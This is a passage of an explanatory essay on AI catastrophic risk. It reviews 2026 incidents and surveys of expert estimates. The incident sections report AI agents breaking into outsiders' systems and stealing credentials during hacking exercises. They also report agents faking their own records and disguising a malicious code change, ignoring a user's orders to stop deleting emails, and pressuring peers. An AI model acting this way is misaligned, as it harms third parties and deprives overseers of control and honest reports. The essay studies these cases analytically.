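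No one can yet observe how a superintelligence would behave. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and watch what happened, but the equivalent test would mean giving a superintelligence a real chance to overpower people. Extrapolating from today's models is inconclusive because they cheat more on harder tasks, but some newer models misbehave less than their predecessors.

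## Incidents with AI agents in real use

Researchers can limit the harm from laboratory tests, but in 2026 AI agents harmed companies that had not agreed to any test. In the largest incidents, agents broke into real systems during what began as security tests. Some safeguards had been switched off for those tests, so the incidents are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

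In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In a set of exercises called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to break in only through a particular weakness. Many of the 898 exercises were probably impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but the agents found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models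 and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

The agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's systems, stole passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

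OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, whose agents were already using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents crashed the software store, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests two days later, and within about a day new agents had set up another message board. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

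Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that lost access. One considered making itself a new credential, found it couldn't, and decided to wait. Another assumed the service was overloaded and also waited. The third posted on the message board that the credential no longer worked.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and about 60 as motivated mainly by scoring. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

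The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They decided against simply submitting the flags because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the permitted weakness. OpenAI used no such scorer, so submitting the flags would have earned them perfect scores.

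This belief also led the agents to try to falsify their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. The agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer but rarely about hiding from people. One, however, gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. None alerted a human, and at most six seem to have considered it. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of this material. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

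OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Probing of this kind became more common as training went on.

### Claude on the open internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same partner company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

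| Model | Task | Harm to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | Retrieve a flag from a machine that shut down partway through | Broke into unrelated systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
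| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat app | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Complete a similar exercise, whose target it accidentally cut off | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

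Anthropic found the incidents later by searching its records, so nobody told the models to stop while they were running. The public software library's operators removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session ended.

The Opus 4.6 case is almost the reverse of shutdown resistance. Once the model found that it had made its task impossible, it used a command that should have ended the exercise. The command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other machines to attack.

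Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases it covered as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, the company had decided it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames the model's recklessness in pursuing the task and its bias towards interpreting evidence in ways that let it continue. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has also agreed to let METR investigate independently.

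### The agent that kept deleting emails

Some smaller incidents involved agents at work outside any test. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes three from early 2026:

- A software engineer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to his project, and the agent published an article attacking him.
- Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, and it ignored her repeated orders to stop.
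- A Chinese AI agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a group campaigning against the race to superintelligence, retells other people's reports in an opinion piece. He doesn't say what task any of the three agents had been working on. He says nobody knows why the Chinese agent mined cryptocurrency. It could have been gathering resources for a task, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, or somebody could have told it to make money. The attack on the engineer looks like retaliation against a person who obstructed the agent, but whether it was also depends on what the agent's owner had asked for.

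Yue's agent matters most here because it kept doing harm after she told it to stop. She then did what Krueger calls "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug", which stopped it. He doesn't report that the agent did anything to prevent this.

An agent could ignore an order like hers for several reasons. It might not read new messages until it has finished a batch of work. It might lose an earlier instruction when its software shortens a long conversation. Or it might understand the order but give priority to tidying the inbox. Krueger's account fits all three explanations, and only the last would be a small version of the scenario. The agent later admitted that it had broken Yue's rule, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a language model can recognise a broken rule when somebody points it out, whatever caused the mistake.

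### Confusion, poor instructions or faulty set-up

Anthropic could test such explanations for its own incidents. It restarted the models from points in the original records, changed one detail, and checked whether they still went ahead.

A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of a game should stop when it learns the company is real. This was partly true of the unreleased research model. When Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time. Without that statement, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, even when they started from the point where it had originally recognised the company and stopped.

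Confusion is a weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did. In replays of the moment just before it committed itself to publishing the malicious software, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

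Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as something the organisers had arranged. Anthropic hadn't told it which systems were off limits. In replays, Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Better instructions would probably have prevented this incident, though most people wouldn't need to be told not to delete a stranger's account.

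A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. An instruction that works in a short test can therefore fail in a job that lasts all day.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told the rules and knew they were breaking them. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The rules did influence a few of them. When an agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI has since found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these exercises.

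Faulty set-up contributed to all the test incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face break-in more of a containment story than an attacker story. One of the investigators of the break-in called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Both descriptions can be right, because the test's poor isolation explains how agents reached Hugging Face but not why they attacked it.

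Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same for all three, so differences between the models must explain part of the gap. Before doing harm, the newer models always said, correctly in this case, that the exercise was a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it access, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain that case.

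### Was any of them defending its goal?

In all the test incidents, an AI harmed outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, which is the first half of the scenario. OpenAI's agents were also goal-oriented in MIRI's sense. When they couldn't solve an exercise, they tried to replace the target program, tamper with the records and learn how the scorer worked.

The scenario also requires a system that resists correction. Nobody tried to change these agents' goals, so none of them faced a choice like Gandhi's about the pill. OpenAI's agents evaded security checks, and an agent that treats every barrier as a problem to solve might also try to get around an off switch. But the checks were obstacles to an exercise, and there is no sign that the agents saw them as attempts at correction.

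Some agents were willing to end their own runs. To find out how the scorer worked, the agents needed volunteers for experiments that would probably stop the volunteer from finishing its task. In one exchange, the agent in charge would approve the test only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Others hesitated, and their peers pressured them.

This counts against the view that AI agents will cling to survival, but less strongly against the theory of instrumental convergence. Most volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at the flag. Suppose an agent values passing at 10 points and thinks it has a 2% chance left. Carrying on is then worth only 0.2 points to it, so even a slight wish to help the others would be enough to make it volunteer. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI doesn't need to survive as long as something else keeps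 pursuing its goals.

The Claude models gave up readily when they had a proper way to do so. Anthropic replayed the unreleased model's exercise, adding a command that let it abandon a broken task without penalty. The model used the command every time, within four steps of finding that its target had shut down. A system that put finishing the task above everything else would have kept looking for the flag.

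None of this shows that the agents would have accepted being switched off. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped without any apparent warning, so they had no opportunity to resist. An agent can resist only if it knows somebody is about to stop it and has some way to prevent it. Yue's agent came closest to meeting those conditions, but Krueger reports only that it went on deleting.

### Failures make the news

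Reported failures can't establish how often AI agents fail, because nobody writes an article when an agent sorts an inbox correctly. Krueger writes that one incident is a curiosity but "three in three weeks is a pattern". Whether three is a lot depends on how many tasks AI does, and more than a billion people use it. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of a billion people gave AI one task a day, that would be 21 billion tasks in three weeks, and three failures would be one in 7 billion. If the public heard about only one in every thousand such failures, the true rate would be one in 7 million. The rate for agents must be higher, because most people use AI for conversations in which it has no power to delete or publish anything.

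Companies' searches of their own records are more informative because they cover runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found the four incidents and no others as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Even so, four in 481 million is a misleading measure of how safe the models are. Only 9.2 million of those records showed signs of possible internet access, and few of those can have involved both an impossible task and a way onto the internet. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 did serious harm most of the time. The incidents may be rare mainly because these situations are rare, and the situations could become more common as people give agents longer tasks and more access.

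Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in after the victim had gone public. The agents left plenty of evidence in both cases, and an agent that hid its actions well might not be included in any count of incidents.

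## What experts believe, and how far that counts

People can't work out how likely a catastrophe is from experiments and incidents, so they often quote experts' estimates instead. The most familiar estimate, 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers running the survey emailed 18,459 working addresses in October 2023, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

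### The 5% figure

Each researcher answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

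The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would also have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The question about losing control comes closest to describing a misaligned superintelligence, and it has the highest median. Taken literally, the numbers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, but the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

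Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a millionfold lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey, Grace doubts that respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny probability, since many others wrote 10% or more.

She also answers the suspicion that worried researchers were more eager to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, having discussed the subject a few times at most. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result. But the matching medians also make it hard to treat 5% as the product of special knowledge.

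Some other answers are more useful because they concern particular parts of the scenario. About 82% of respondents thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the eleven traits listed, taking actions to gain power was the only one the typical respondent considered less likely than not. Researchers in 2023 therefore found reward hacking much more plausible than power-seeking.

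### Other questions and other experts

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey from the summer of 2024, which 99,516 authors of AI papers were invited to take. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes every survey somebody started, and the responses analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan's team also criticises Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

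The two surveys are compatible. Many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but very few rank it as their top concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% expects it not to happen, and could reasonably worry more about fake news, which already exists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. "Slow" meant that AI in 2030 would still be a capable assistant, and "rapid" that it could match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis five months after the survey closed, which makes the slow scenario harder to believe,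 at least for intellectual work. A catastrophe could meet the survey's definition without causing extinction or involving an AI that resisted correction.

The choice of experts matters at least as much. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions, put it at about 2%. For another study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% before the talks, on a question adapted from Grace's. The audience had chosen to attend,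 so it was not a random sample.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 models to Grace's question. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers aren't 241 independent opinions.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. These are the shares who agreed with some of the statements:

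| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
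| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best scientists | 27% |

The answers tended to form two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. They disagreed especially sharply about the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics averaged 2.9.

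Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

However, the correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave each participant a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and it barely changed anyone's mind. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that one good explanation would persuade sceptics.

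### Which claims the best-known experts accept

MIRI accepts every claim in its argument and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, take each claim in the argument seriously but are not sure that all of them hold. MIRI quotes Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

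*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as putting the chance of AI catastrophe at 0%. He denies that machines would want to preserve themselves, so he rejects the claim that they would resist being stopped. But Omohundro's chess robot would hide to avoid being switched off even if it had no wish to survive, because it couldn't play chess while off. LeCun's objection therefore works only if designers can also give machines objectives that resistance wouldn't serve.

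Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt other steps in the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, people will have time to respond, and the claim that nobody could stop a misaligned AI becomes much weaker. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. MIRI would answer that resilience helps only against failures that people survive.

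Many researchers had similar doubts about the first claim. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general, human-like abilities. A researcher who believes this may dismiss the scenario without having a view on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

Fairly modest disagreements about each claim can produce enormous disagreements about the total. MIRI's 90% needs about 98% confidence in each of its five claims. Lower totals need much less, if all five claims are equally likely:

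| Overall chance | Chance of each claim |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptical forecasters) | 26% |
| 5% (the median in Grace's survey) | 55% |
| 20% (Bengio in 2023) | 72% |
| 50% (close to Hinton in 2024) | 87% |

None of these people calculated their answers this way, and some were thinking of other dangers too. But a researcher who finds each of the five claims slightly more likely than not would arrive at about 5%, and so would one who is certain of four and gives the last a 5% chance. So you learn more by asking which claim somebody doubts than by comparing totals.

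### What people at AI companies say

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several researchers at AI companies then gave their own estimates. Most of the estimates below appear in the notes to an essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

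| Researcher | Chance of extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these would make no sense. Williams could believe his 70% and still think extinction unlikely if he expected governments to step in. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, gave no figure but now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

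The heads of some AI companies have also spoken of possible catastrophe for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

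In November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They accepted that people could lose control of a superintelligence but assumed that developers can recognise the danger in time and stop. They promised what they would do but did not estimate how likely the danger is.

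Such statements can look like marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives tone down their fears for the press. Companies also have a reason to play down dangers that could lead to regulation.

Critics of the companies have interests too. Safety organisations raise money by arguing that the danger is serious, and researchers who study discrimination or privacy compete with them for attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of Grace's survey over its links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it is used to pay respondents, which reduces bias.

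People also choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe. Somebody who thinks AI can't become very powerful is unlikely to spend a career making it safe. In the other direction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. So an expert's job is a poor reason to believe or dismiss their estimate.

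Experts' views on policy are easier to interpret than their probabilities. Sandle (2026) reports, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want that without thinking extinction likely, since a 5% chance might be reason enough.

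### Forecasts that nobody can check

Researchers' record of forecasting AI's abilities is not encouraging. In 2023, respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. They also gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

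These mistakes don't show that the same people underestimate the danger, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting what it will want or how governments will react. Superforecasters have better records, but they earned them on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble earlier ones, and the arrival of a superintelligence would be unprecedented.

A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain on each of 200 days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence and may not survive it if the pessimists are right. But an estimate with a date can lose credibility. Suppose nobody regulates AI or slows it down, and humanity is still here in September 2029. Williams gave that outcome a 30% chance, and a sceptic who put the risk at 1%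 gave it 99%, so the odds would shift by a factor of 3.3 in the sceptic's favour. Irving's 50% estimate has no date, so it could remain credible after any number of years without a catastrophe.
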